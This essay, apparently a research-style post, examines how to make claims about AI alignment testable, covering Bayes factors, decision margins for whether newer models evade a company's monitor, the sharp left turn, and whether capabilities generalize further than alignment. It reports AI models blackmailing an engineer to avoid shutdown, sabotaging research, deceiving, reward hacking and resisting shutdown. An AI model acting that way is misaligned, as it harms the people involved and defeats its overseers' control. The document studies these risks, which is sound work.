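The Bayes factor for H against the opposite claim, that the difference is negative, is q/(1 − q), which has no such limit. If q is 0.999, the data favor H over the opposite claim by 999 to 1 but favor H over U, "could go either way," by only 1.998 to 1. The data can also count strongly against H. If q is 0.001, the Bayes factor of H against U is 0.002, so the data favor U by 500 to 1.

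How much we learn from testing a directional prediction therefore depends on what the other side predicted. Foucault's experiment was informative because two theories of light predicted opposite results. If an optimist about AI says that alignment will hold up better than capability and a pessimist says the reverse, one clear result on a scale both accept could decide between them. If the optimist says only that nobody knows which will hold up better, the same result can at most double the odds in the pessimist's favor.

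The limit of 2 also assumes even odds. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the probability that U gave to the predicted direction beforehand. Suppose U gives a 95% probability that next year's models will score higher on a programming test. Someone who correctly predicts a rise then gains a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If U had given the predicted direction only a 10% chance, the limit would be 10.

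Stating a size has the same effect as predicting something unexpected. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of another of Meehl's papers, gives the example of a quantity that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. "Above 0" covers half of that range, while "between 0.1 and 0.3" covers a tenth. If all values were equally likely beforehand, confirming the narrow prediction could increase support for the theory by up to a factor of 10. If the result is 0.4, the vague prediction succeeds and the narrow one fails, but only by a twentieth of the range. According to the summary, Meehl would have given more attention to the theory that narrowly missed.

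A prediction that states a size can also fail because the result is too large. Lykken made generous guesses about how many patients hold the belief that Sapolsky described and how often it would disturb their eating. On those guesses, about 33% of the patients who saw frogs should have had eating disorders. The actual figure was 61%, which is in the predicted direction but high enough to count against the theory.

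### Several directions at once

Lykken's solution was to make a theory predict several directions. If each prediction has an even chance of being right by luck and they are independent, a worthless theory gets all n right with probability (½)ⁿ, so the Bayes factor can be as high as 2ⁿ. Five correct predictions allow a factor of up to 32, which would raise a theory's probability of being true from 1% to about 24%. Ten correct predictions allow a factor of up to 1,024, which would raise it from 1% to about 91%.

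Predicting a complete order works similarly. There are k! ways to rank k items, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. If all the orders are equally likely beforehand, a correct prediction is worth up to a factor of k!. Suppose a researcher predicts which of four kinds of pressure will make a model lie most often, which second most often, and so on. There are 24 possible orders, so a correct prediction is worth up to a factor of 24. The ranking contains six pairwise comparisons, but they depend on each other, so it isn't worth a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If threats cause more lies than flattery, and flattery more than bribes, then threats must cause more lies than bribes.

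Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, defended this approach. He agreed that a single success only weakly supports a theory, but attributed this to the directional prediction, not the significance test. He argued that a typical study is complex enough for a theory to make several directional predictions, and that the theory has reasonable support if all or most of them succeed.

If a theory is to get credit for predicting most directions correctly, "most" has to mean nearly all. A worthless theory would by chance get at least nine out of ten directions right about 1% of the time, at least eight about 5% of the time, and at least seven about 17% of the time. Meehl was scathing about reviews that treat seven successes and three failures as a good record. Successes and failures shouldn't count equally, because a failed prediction contradicts the theory (or one of its auxiliary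 assumptions), while a successful one is merely consistent with it.

The calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent, which Lykken admitted is rare. Predictions from one theory often share assumptions, and researchers often test them on the same people. In AI, capability scores tend to rise together across benchmarks. If a new model outscores an old one on the first of five programming tests, it will probably do so on the other four. If a worthless theory has a 1/4 chance of getting all five directions right, instead of 1/32, then getting them right raises the odds in the theory's favor by a factor of at most 4.

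Assuming even odds is often unrealistic too. Meehl noted that researchers can guess many directions from common sense alone, because good qualities tend to go together. If common sense gets each direction right 80% of the time, five correct and independent predictions favor the theory over common sense by a factor of at most 1/0.8⁵, or about 3.

Meehl's strongest objection concerns which results get published. He imagined 100 studies of a true theory and 100 of a worthless one, with plausible guesses for the power of the tests, the reliability of the auxiliary assumptions and the crud factor:

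| | True theory | Worthless theory |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that succeed | 59 | 43 |
| Studies that fail | 41 | 57 |
| Failures that get published | 11 | 15 |
| Published success rate | 84% | 74% |

Journals publish all the successes, but researchers submit only about half of the failures, and journals accept about half of those. The published records then differ by only ten percentage points.

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, gives an example of a relative claim that remained unsettled after many papers. In the 1960s, psychologists published 196 papers on the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. A 1973 review concluded that nobody yet knew how the risk-taking of real-life groups compared with that of individuals.

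These objections weaken Leventhal's defense but don't defeat it. A researcher would avoid most of the problems Meehl describes by listing ten directional predictions in advance, choosing ones that common sense doesn't settle, drawing them from different kinds of tests and publishing every result. Counting successes in other people's published results would not avoid those problems.

In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (January 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts the argument behind Meehl's paradox but doubts that social scientists should respond by building precise models like those in physics, which he thinks would grossly oversimplify human behavior. He would rather they build the best models they can, expect them to fail and keep improving them. A reader replied that a directional prediction can still be a strong test if the opposite direction was a real possibility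 and excluding it would be informative. The Bayes factors support this point, since a correct directional prediction provides the most evidence when a rival expected the opposite direction.

### A margin taken from the decision

Gelman's doubt is about theories that predict exact values. Setting a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, requires much less. Meehl describes a theorist who can't say how large a correlation should be but admits, if pressed, that anything below 0.35 would hardly fit the theory. With that minimum, a correlation in the predicted direction can still refute the theory by being too small.

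When a claim is supposed to guide a decision, the margin can be the smallest difference that would change the decision. Meehl points out that nobody would bother with a fertilizer that raises the wheat yield by 2% but costs 20% more, even though it does grow more wheat.

The same reasoning works for the company with the monitor. Suppose its agents try to break the rules about 200 times a month, and its engineers have time to repair the damage from 10 more missed attempts a month than they handle now. Ten is 5% of 200, so the company can cope if the miss rate rises by up to 5 percentage points, but it needs a better monitor if the rate rises by more. The critic's claim then becomes "newer models get past the monitor more often, by more than 5 percentage points". Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, proposed a "good-enough principle" to resolve Meehl's paradox,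 and they stress Popper's demand that researchers decide before an experiment which results they will accept as a refutation. The company and the critic should likewise agree on the 5 points before the test.

The result should be a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated tests. Comparing the interval with the margin on both sides of zero has four possible outcomes. The table gives an invented example of each.

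| Outcome for "newer models get past the monitor more often" | Where the 95% interval lies | Attempts with each model | Miss rate, older and newer model | Rise in points, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Entirely above +5 | 1,000 | 20%, 32% | 12 (8.2 to 15.8) |
| Refuted | Entirely below −5 | 1,000 | 20%, 10% | −10 (−13.1 to −6.9) |
| Too small to matter | Entirely between −5 and +5 | 4,000 | 20%, 22% | 2 (0.2 to 3.8) |
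| Undecided | Anywhere else | 100 | 20%, 26% | 6 (−5.6 to 17.6) |

The margin matters most in the test with 4,000 attempts. The interval there lies entirely above zero, so without a margin the critic could announce a statistically significant success. But the interval also excludes any rise of 5 points or more, so the company can keep its monitor. The critic's directional claim is probably true, but the conclusion the critic wanted to draw from it is false.

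A margin also removes Meehl's paradox. If the true rise is 2 points, more data make the critic's original claim more likely to succeed but a claim of a rise above 5 points more likely to fail. Better experiments are then more likely to refute a mistaken claim, as in physics.

Equivalence testing is a way to show that a difference is too small to matter. Drug regulators use it for generic medicines. They typically compare how much of the generic and the original the body absorbs, and require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a test on a handful of patients would rarely find one even if the drugs were quite different.

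The test with 100 attempts has this weakness. It found no significant difference between the models, but that result is compatible with a rise of 17 points, so the company shouldn't report that the newer model is no harder to catch. The blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?* makes a similar point about Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. If astronomers had seen no bending in 1919, they would have been right to blame the difficulty of measuring so small an effect. Meehl had complained about researchers who welcome a success but don't accept a failure as a refutation. The post argues that this can be reasonable when a test had little chance of detecting the effect.

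The excuse is fair only if it was available before the test. The company and the critic can calculate beforehand how many attempts they need. If both models get past the monitor 20% of the time, a test needs about 1,700 attempts with each model to have a 90% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than 5 percentage points, and halving that margin quadruples the number of attempts.

Some intervals rule out the critic's claim but don't meet the criteria for the outcome "refuted". An interval from −8 to −2 counts as undecided because it doesn't show whether the fall is large enough to matter. But it excludes a rise of 5 points, so the critic can't use it to argue for a new monitor.

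People can still disagree about the margin. Someone who thinks a single missed attempt could be catastrophic might set it at 1 point, which would require a test about 25 times as large, with roughly 42,000 attempts per model. That disagreement is about how much harm the company should tolerate. More tests of the monitor won't settle it, but they can show which of the two margins a rise exceeds.

A margin taken from a decision also doesn't explain why the rate rose. Suppose the company trains five copies of the older model, differing only in their random starting values, and their miss rates vary by up to 7 points. A rise of 6 points in the newer model would still leave the engineers with more damage than they can repair. But the critic could not cite the rise as evidence that more advanced models are better at deception, because retraining the old model can produce a difference just as large.

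## Claims about what happens "eventually" or "once" AI is capable enough

The critic who predicted that newer models would get past a company's monitor more often could respond to a failed test by saying the rise was still to come. Agreeing on a margin for the size of the difference doesn't prevent this reply, because it doesn't set a date. Many claims about AI leave the date open with words such as "eventually" or "once systems are capable enough". Some of these wordings make a claim much harder to refute than others do.

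### Three claims about one series of results

Let g(t) be the gap between two quantities at time t. Here it is the loss of alignment minus the loss of capability under some distribution shift, on a scale that both sides accept, so a positive gap means that capability held up better. Someone who thinks capability is more robust could be making any of these claims:

- The gap is always positive.
- From some time on, the gap stays positive.
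- The gap is positive by the time systems reach capability level L.

The table applies them to seven invented models, with L set at 60.

| Model | Capability level | Gap | "Always positive" | "Positive from some time on" | "Positive by level 60" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +3 | Survives | Open | Untested |
| 2 | 28 | +1 | Survives | Open | Untested |
| 3 | 37 | −2 | Refuted | Open | Untested |
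| 4 | 45 | +2 | Refuted | Open | Untested |
| 5 | 54 | −1 | Refuted | Open | Untested |
| 6 | 63 | −2 | Refuted | Open | Refuted |
| 7 | 71 | +4 | Refuted | Open | Refuted |

Model 3 refutes the first claim if its gap is clearly below zero, and no later result can change that. The first five models can't count against the claim about level 60 because they haven't reached that level, but Model 6 has reached it and refutes the claim.

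The seven results neither prove nor refute the claim that the gap stays positive from some time on. Its defender could have dated the lasting lead from model 1, then from model 4, and now from model 7. The results also don't refute the opposite claim, that the gap eventually stays negative, because its defender can call model 7 the last exception. No finite number of further results would prove or refute either claim.

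A threshold helps make a claim refutable only if someone specifies its level. "Above some level of capability, the gap stays positive" leaves the level open, unlike the claim about level 60. If capability keeps rising past every level, this means the same as "from some time on, the gap stays positive", which no finite record can refute.

### What a finite record can establish

Formal learning theory studies which questions an inquirer can reliably answer from a growing series of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), revised in June 2026, calls a hypothesis refutable if, whenever it is false, a finite number of observations will eventually contradict it, and verifiable if, whenever it is true, a finite number will eventually establish it.

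"All observed ravens are black" can be refuted but not verified, while a statement that something exists, such as Popper's "there is a white raven somewhere", can be verified but not refuted. The philosopher Kevin Kelly says that a hypothesis has Hume's problem if it is true but will never be verified, and Popper's problem if it is false but will never be refuted. "The gap is always positive" can have only Hume's problem. "From some time on, the gap stays positive" has Hume's problem if it is true and Popper's problem if it is false.

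The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a claim of the same form, "all but finitely many swans are white". If an ornithologist has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions. Someone who keeps this hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it could see only black swans from then on and never give it up.

A better rule is to hold either "all but finitely many are white" or "all but finitely many are black", and to switch only when more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other color. If one of the two hypotheses is correct, the exceptions eventually run out and this rule settles on the right answer. It can be wrong before then, and the ornithologist never learns that it has settled. The seven results in the table can't show whether "eventually positive" is right, but a person using this rule would hold that view after model 1, whichever view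 they started with, and would never switch back, because negative gaps never make up more than half of the results.

The rule also depends on the gap eventually settling on one side. If the gap could keep changing sign forever, no rule is guaranteed to work. Under any rule, the gap could stay positive until we declare a lasting lead, then stay negative until we withdraw the declaration, and so on. This might happen in a contest where each side keeps responding to the other's latest advance.

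According to a theorem in the field, an inquirer can reliably settle on the correct hypothesis exactly when each candidate is equivalent to a list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". "Eventually the gap stays positive" is equivalent to such a list: "it stays positive from 2027 on, or from 2028 on, or from 2029 on", and so on. One clear negative gap in 2030 would refute all three of those dated claims. The speaker has claimed that at least one item on the list is true without saying which, so a critic can ask which items they would bet on.

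Watkins showed in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) how the chance of a refutation shrinks as a claim's limits widen. If a mermaid exists in a region we can search completely, we are certain to find her. If we can search only a tenth of the region, the chance is 10%. If the region has no boundary, the claim that she exists gives us no reason to expect to see her.

The longer the period a prediction covers, the less each year without the predicted event counts against it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a sudden breakdown of alignment within five years, with each year equally likely. After two years without a breakdown, they should lower the chance to about 38%. If the period were 50 years, they should lower it only to 49%. If they set no time limit, those two years give them no reason to lower it at all.

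Watkins proposed making such claims refutable by adding limits to them. Nobody can refute "a cure for this disease exists", but a researcher who works hard for three years without finding a cure has in effect refuted the claim that three years' hard research would find one.

### The sharp left turn as a claim about timing

Soares expects that "at some point" a team will build an AI whose capabilities generalize far enough for it to master whole sciences. This claim has no date, so no finite record can refute it. He also expects alignment to fail once this happens, and a single such system that stayed aligned would refute that claim.

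Such a system is hard to recognize. Soares describes it as having "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. This invites a circular defense, in which someone takes a very capable system's good behavior as a sign that it isn't yet intelligent in the dangerous way.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes a more specific threshold in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He identifies the turn with the arrival of AI that learns autonomously and without an obvious limit. Such learning involves generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on those. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics. They would have gained it without new data, by repeating these steps many times, and another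 month would take them further.

AI can already do this where an external checker judges its work perfectly. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, was given a simulator that recognized checkmate. Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, do the same in mathematics. But people also make progress in fields without such a checker, such as law and military strategy, because they can tell whether ideas make sense and fit together. They made progress in mathematics this way long before proof assistants existed. Byrnes's threshold is an AI that can run the whole loop in any field.

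When he wrote, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not do this to any significant degree. They could often judge an idea well, but their judgments did not accumulate. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, but a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it, so the model can record a correction only in its context window, the text it is currently processing.

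Neither making models larger nor using AI to automate AI research meets this criterion, because in both cases something outside the model improves it. Byrnes points out that humans have basically the same brains as 100,000 years ago, but went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is therefore not evidence that we have passed the threshold.

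Byrnes would also bet that the turn will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. So a smooth decline in alignment over two years would fit his view, and a first month with no visible decline would not refute it.

### What present systems could show

Byrnes thinks observing today's models can't settle whether alignment will survive the turn, because the turn hasn't happened. Such observations can still show how close it is. In comments on his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he describes a test. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer, to see whether it could build on the ideas and make further progress.

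Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not. A language model processes its context through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. The concepts in linear algebra build on each other, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. Byrnes thinks this takes more sequential steps than the layers allow. The model could write notes to itself, but it would read them with the same unchanged weights, so they would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks.

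Another commenter disagreed, arguing that each token the model writes goes back in as input, which gives it more steps, and that training could teach it to write explanations its early layers can use quickly. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test but found it plausible that continued scaling would fix this.

Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. A success would count heavily against his account of what language models can't do. A failure would support him but apply only to the model tested, since his opponent also expects current models to fail.

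For a more direct test modeled on the example of the mathematicians, researchers could leave a system running for a month without new data or outside retraining, and test it every week on problems it couldn't solve at the start. If its gains leveled off, its learning would not be open-ended. AI systems have proved long-standing conjectures since Byrnes wrote his review, but that is weaker evidence of open-ended learning, because a system can prove a conjecture and retain nothing once the session ends.

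Someone still has to decide whether a result meets the criterion. A commenter brought up Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network converts a document almost instantly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes answered that this was not "real" continual learning as he had defined it. He had at least published the definition first. But if the person making a prediction also judges whether its threshold has been met, opponents have little reason to trust the verdict. A pass mark on the month-long test would let anyone check the verdict.

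### Regime changes

Some systems do change their behavior at a threshold, so "we haven't reached the threshold yet" isn't necessarily an excuse. Water shrinks as it cools from 20 °C to 4 °C, then expands as it cools further. Precise measurements taken only between 20 °C and 5 °C would show a smooth trend, but extrapolating that trend to 2 °C would give a wrong prediction.

There are reasons to expect something similar in AI. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static model. If a system keeps learning after its developers test it, a good test result may not describe the system people are using a month later. Soares cites the arrival of humans as a precedent. Animal records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity rose sharply once humans built machines, and nobody could have predicted the new figures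 from the trend among birds.

A reader of Byrnes's review countered that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that align one will probably align the next, and a turn without warning would be surprising. This is a good argument as long as successive models differ only in degree. It is weaker if one of the small steps is from fixed weights to weights that change during use.

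A pessimist who appeals to a regime change, though, has to discount bad results as well as good ones, since both come from below the threshold. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, and that the company mitigated most of this before release. Leike, who leads alignment research there, sees solid evidence that Anthropic can manage such problems while scaling up reinforcement learning. A pessimist who dismisses that success because it came before the threshold can't also cite the deception as a sign of what is coming.

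### What makes a threshold clause fair

The claim about water meets three requirements. A thermometer shows when the water reaches 4 °C, regardless of its volume. An experimenter can specify the 4 °C threshold before the experiment. The claim also predicts what happens above the threshold, so the experimenter can start testing it at 20 °C.

Soares's clause fails the first requirement if only misbehavior can show that a system is intelligent in the relevant way. Byrnes's clause better meets this requirement, because researchers could measure whether a system keeps learning without examining its alignment. Soares and Byrnes both stated their conditions in advance, but neither quantified them.

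Soares's claim does cover the period before the turn, and the improvement he predicted on alignment measures seems to be happening. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. But optimists expected improvement too, and if both sides gave it about the same probability, the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the improvement barely favors either side.

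A better prediction would be one the two sides disagree on. For example, researchers could give two copies of a model the same month of work, let only one learn by updating its weights, and then compare their alignment. Byrnes worries that new ideas and options will weaken the motives instilled by training. If he is right, the copy that learned should drift further from its original behavior, and further still in a second month. If repeated trials with increasingly open-ended learning showed no drift, that would be evidence against his worry before any system ran the full loop. It would not rule out a sudden change later, and Byrnes doubts that tests before deployment can ever give high confidence.

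A defender might also move the threshold after a failure. If an AI passes the month-long test in every field and stays aligned, the defender could reply that the real threshold is higher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his distinction between rescues that make new testable predictions and rescues that don't. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper complained that when capitalism failed to collapse as Marxists had predicted, they blamed counter-revolutionaries and predicted nothing new. Raising the threshold is acceptable if the defender says how far and what should happen there, because the revised claim can then be refuted too.

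### Whether the threshold is near

Forecasts of when AI will learn continually depend on what counts as learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this approach, in which models keep notes and search long contexts, will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Byrnes would not count this as learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that continual learning through changes to the weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

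Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The date makes the prediction easier to refute, but the vagueness of "satisfying" offsets much of that advantage. Someone who is satisfied when a model keeps good notes and someone who requires lasting changes to its weights could disagree about whether the same models fulfilled the prediction.

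Geoffrey Irving's threshold is a level of ability rather than Byrnes's way of learning, and a system might reach one before the other. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), recorded in June, Irving said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thinks companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Leike, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, expects safeguards to evolve gradually along with the models, which makes any single threshold less important.

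Byrnes and Irving both place the decisive transition in the future, so well-behaved models in 2026 don't refute what either of them says about it. Irving could also be wrong about his range of dates. If no superhuman system exists by the middle of 2029, that will count against an early arrival, but it won't show whether alignment would have survived.

### "By default"

Soares writes that alignment will fail "by default", meaning without technical solutions to the core problems. This phrase limits the claim to certain circumstances, much as "once" limits a claim to a certain period. Like "once", it can protect the claim from refutation, because a defender can attribute any well-aligned system to an effort beyond the default.

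What counts as the default also changes. A training method that is an unusual precaution one year may be standard practice a few years later. If it works, an optimist can say the default turned out to be safe, while a pessimist can say somebody solved the problem.

The optimistic version of the claim has the same weakness. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* cites an Anthropic result on reward hacking, in which a model games the measure its training rewards. Telling the model during training that this was acceptable reduced misalignment. The essay also says companies probably now have models monitor their own hacking. Both are deliberate interventions, so a pessimist could reply that alignment that depends on them doesn't happen by default. The biggest objection the essay considers is that AI systems may not yet be capable enough to take over, which also depends on a capability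 threshold.

To make "by default" testable, the speaker has to name a training recipe, such as the methods a particular company had published by the end of 2025, applied without changes. Researchers can test a claim about today's systems by using that recipe in many training runs. Testing a claim that alignment will fail by default once AI learns autonomously requires a system that learns autonomously and was trained with the named recipe. If such a system stayed aligned, the claim would be false. The claim would remain untested if the developers had used new alignment methods instead.

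## Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

The reasons people give for thinking that capabilities generalize further than alignment, or the reverse, mostly concern how training works, so they imply predictions about present AI systems, which researchers can test without waiting for future ones.

### Reasons to expect capabilities to go further

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the unintended errors in every training environment damage a model's skills less than its aims, because almost any task rewards general competence. If developers want a model to memorize weather data but train it on the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it will be poor at reciting weather data but will still know more than before. By contrast, if they try to teach honesty but the people who rate the model's answers prefer agreeable ones to sincere ones, the model learns to flatter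 them, and more of the same training makes this worse.

Feedback from the world also keeps correcting errors of skill after training ends. In another of the essay's examples, a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. When its simulation of a suspension bridge goes wrong, the model can trace the error to the logarithm and drop the rule. If training has also given the model a desire to make people depend on it, that desire doesn't make any simulation go wrong. The model may notice the desire, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on what else it wants.

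Another argument starts from the tendency of neural network training to find simple solutions first. If a few compact principles underlie competence in every field, and nothing as compact describes doing what people mean, training should find competence sooner. One measure of a rule's simplicity is its description length, the number of binary digits in the shortest program that specifies it. A standard way of favoring simple rules halves a rule's weight for each extra digit, so a rule that is 10 digits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody knows the description length of either competence or doing what people mean.

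A third argument is that skill and alignment conflict. A system planning a difficult task has to find ways around obstacles, and a person trying to correct it partway through is an obstacle. Better planners should therefore be harder to correct, unless something else in their training offsets this tendency.

### The analogy with evolution

Pessimists also point to humans, the only general intelligence we know. Natural selection shaped human minds for reproduction, and those minds went on to reach the moon and invent condoms. People often try to fix inherited skills that no longer work. For example, they try to stay calm during a math test, where the adrenaline that helped their ancestors escape from tigers gets in the way. But they show no similar interest in bringing their desire for sex back into line with reproduction.

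One critic of the analogy argues that the human jump in capability had a cause that AI development lacks. A brain makes perhaps two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one small change to the genes. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The critic argues that human capabilities took off because culture preserved learning that had previously been lost. AI developers never lost learning on that scale, so they can't get a similar jump by starting to preserve it.

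The critic also rejects the half of the analogy about alignment. Modern people learned what to want while growing up in the modern world, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs than one system before and after its environment changed. The human case therefore doesn't show how well one system's alignment survives such a change, which is what the claim is about. Whether humans are misaligned at all also depends on the target. They look misaligned if evolution was "aiming" at the number of descendants, but fairly well aligned if the target was eating well, gaining status, having sex and raising children.

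These objections seem strong to me as objections to the analogy, but they only remove a piece of evidence.

ce. The claim could still be true for the other reasons. The critic also concedes that AI systems that keep refining their own training data would come closer to the human case, and considers this the riskier route. It resembles the open-ended learning that Byrnes treats as the threshold.

The critic also proposed a test. It uses a list of eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and a list of eleven recent capability advances, such as better ways of dividing computing power between model size and data. A researcher picks one item from each list and checks whether the advance makes the technique less effective. The critic expects serious interference in hardly any of the 88 possible pairs, except those with techniques that depend on a model's internal structure.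 Someone objected that these advances are small and that the real concern is larger ones. That may be right, but anyone who raises this objection before the test should also say how large an advance has to be.

### Reasons to expect alignment to keep up

The length of a description depends on what the listener already knows. A taxi driver, for example, needs only the word "station", not directions. Language models have read an enormous amount about what people value, so alignment may require only a pointer to knowledge they already have. Skill can't be specified as briefly, because it consists largely of the knowledge itself. On this view, alignment takes little extra information to add, and it improves as the model's understanding improves.

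But a short pointer may not be accurate. "What people want" and "what raters approve of" match in nearly all training examples, so a model could base its behavior on either.

Optimists also deny that reality corrects only a model's skills and not its values. Developers penalize a model for answers that people dislike, and this changes the model by the same mathematics as a penalty for a wrong prediction. Pessimists reply that the penalty trains the model to get high ratings, which it can do by deceiving the raters. Developers can repair a flawed rating system once they notice the flaw, but their way of noticing flaws may be flawed too. An optimist in the same discussion answered that people are unreliable mainly in borderline cases, and that they will consistently say they don't want to be killed if they understand what a plan involves. The argument depends largely on that condition, since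 a deceptive system would try to keep people from understanding its plan.

Beren Millidge went further and argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The argument starts from a passing conjecture in a paper about training on human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will like, and the main model, called the policy, learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The conjecture was that reward models usually generalize better than policies.

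Millidge thinks alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities because judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one. A reward model is often a small layer on top of a large language model, and it works even though developers put little effort into it. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can get it. A system can also assume an outcome is bad when it is unsure, but it has no equally simple fallback when it doesn't know how to do something.

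Several of these points are about having values, which is different from acting on someone else's. A child may know exactly what it wants and still not do what its parents want. The small layer works because the large model beneath it already computes most of what it needs, so this point repeats the argument about pointers. A system that assumes the worst will refuse unfamiliar requests, which is aligned behavior only when the user would prefer no action. Millidge grants that a powerful policy could find and exploit a reward model's mistakes, and admits to not fully understanding how training instills values in an agent. The case that AI systems will judge new situations well is therefore stronger than the case that they will act well in them.

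Some evidence about judgment comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, which trained evaluators on math problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and found that they could usefully score solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5. To test Millidge's comparison, a researcher would train an evaluator and a solver on the same easy problems and see which one's performance drops more on the hard ones. Even then, the evaluator would be judging mathematics, so the test would compare two capabilities rather than a capability with alignment.

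The table gives a prediction for each argument that researchers could check on present systems.

| Argument | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reality corrects skill but not aims | After a week on an unfamiliar job with checkable results, a model recovers its skill but not its alignment | Alignment recovers as much as skill |
| Competence has a shorter description | In new situations, separately trained models have similar skills but different aims | Their aims are as similar as their skills |
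| Planners treat correction as an obstacle | With the same alignment training, better planners resist shutdown more | Better planners resist no more, or less |
| Alignment needs only a pointer | A little alignment data improves conduct in very different situations | Improvement stays close to the training examples |
| Preference data also corrects | More accurate ratings reduce misconduct outside training too | Misconduct falls only in familiar situations |
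| Judging is easier than doing | On harder problems, evaluators lose less accuracy than solvers | Solvers lose less |

### Training Claude on ethical dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

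They began by training the model on scenarios much like the test.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals of this kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

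The last dataset differs most from the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice in a chat, whereas in the test the model must act itself, using tools. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice achieved as much as 85 million tokens of data that closely imitated the test.

The difference was larger on an automated audit of other kinds of misconduct. Training on data close to the test didn't reduce misconduct on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on scenarios like the test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

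Training on documents and stories also generalized. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

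The advice result is good evidence for the argument about pointers, because a small amount of data changed behavior in a very different setting. But the data had to be accurate. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better as the last step of preparing the data, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Another detail fits poorly with Millidge's argument. When the team used Anthropic's existing reward model to choose which refusals to train on, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this reward model was poor at identifying good behavior in such scenarios. So in this case, judgment had not generalized well either.

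None of this tests the relative claim. That would also require knowing how much skill the model lost in the same move from chat to acting with tools. The original failure doesn't clearly support the pessimists, even though a model that reads a company's email, finds something compromising and writes a threat has obviously kept its skill. Kutasov and colleagues trace the failure mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. If Claude's training in skills did include tools, as seems likely, the test differed greatly from its safety training but only slightly from its training in skills. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training, even tools that were useless for the task, made misconduct fall somewhat faster.

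### Teaching the reasons before the behavior

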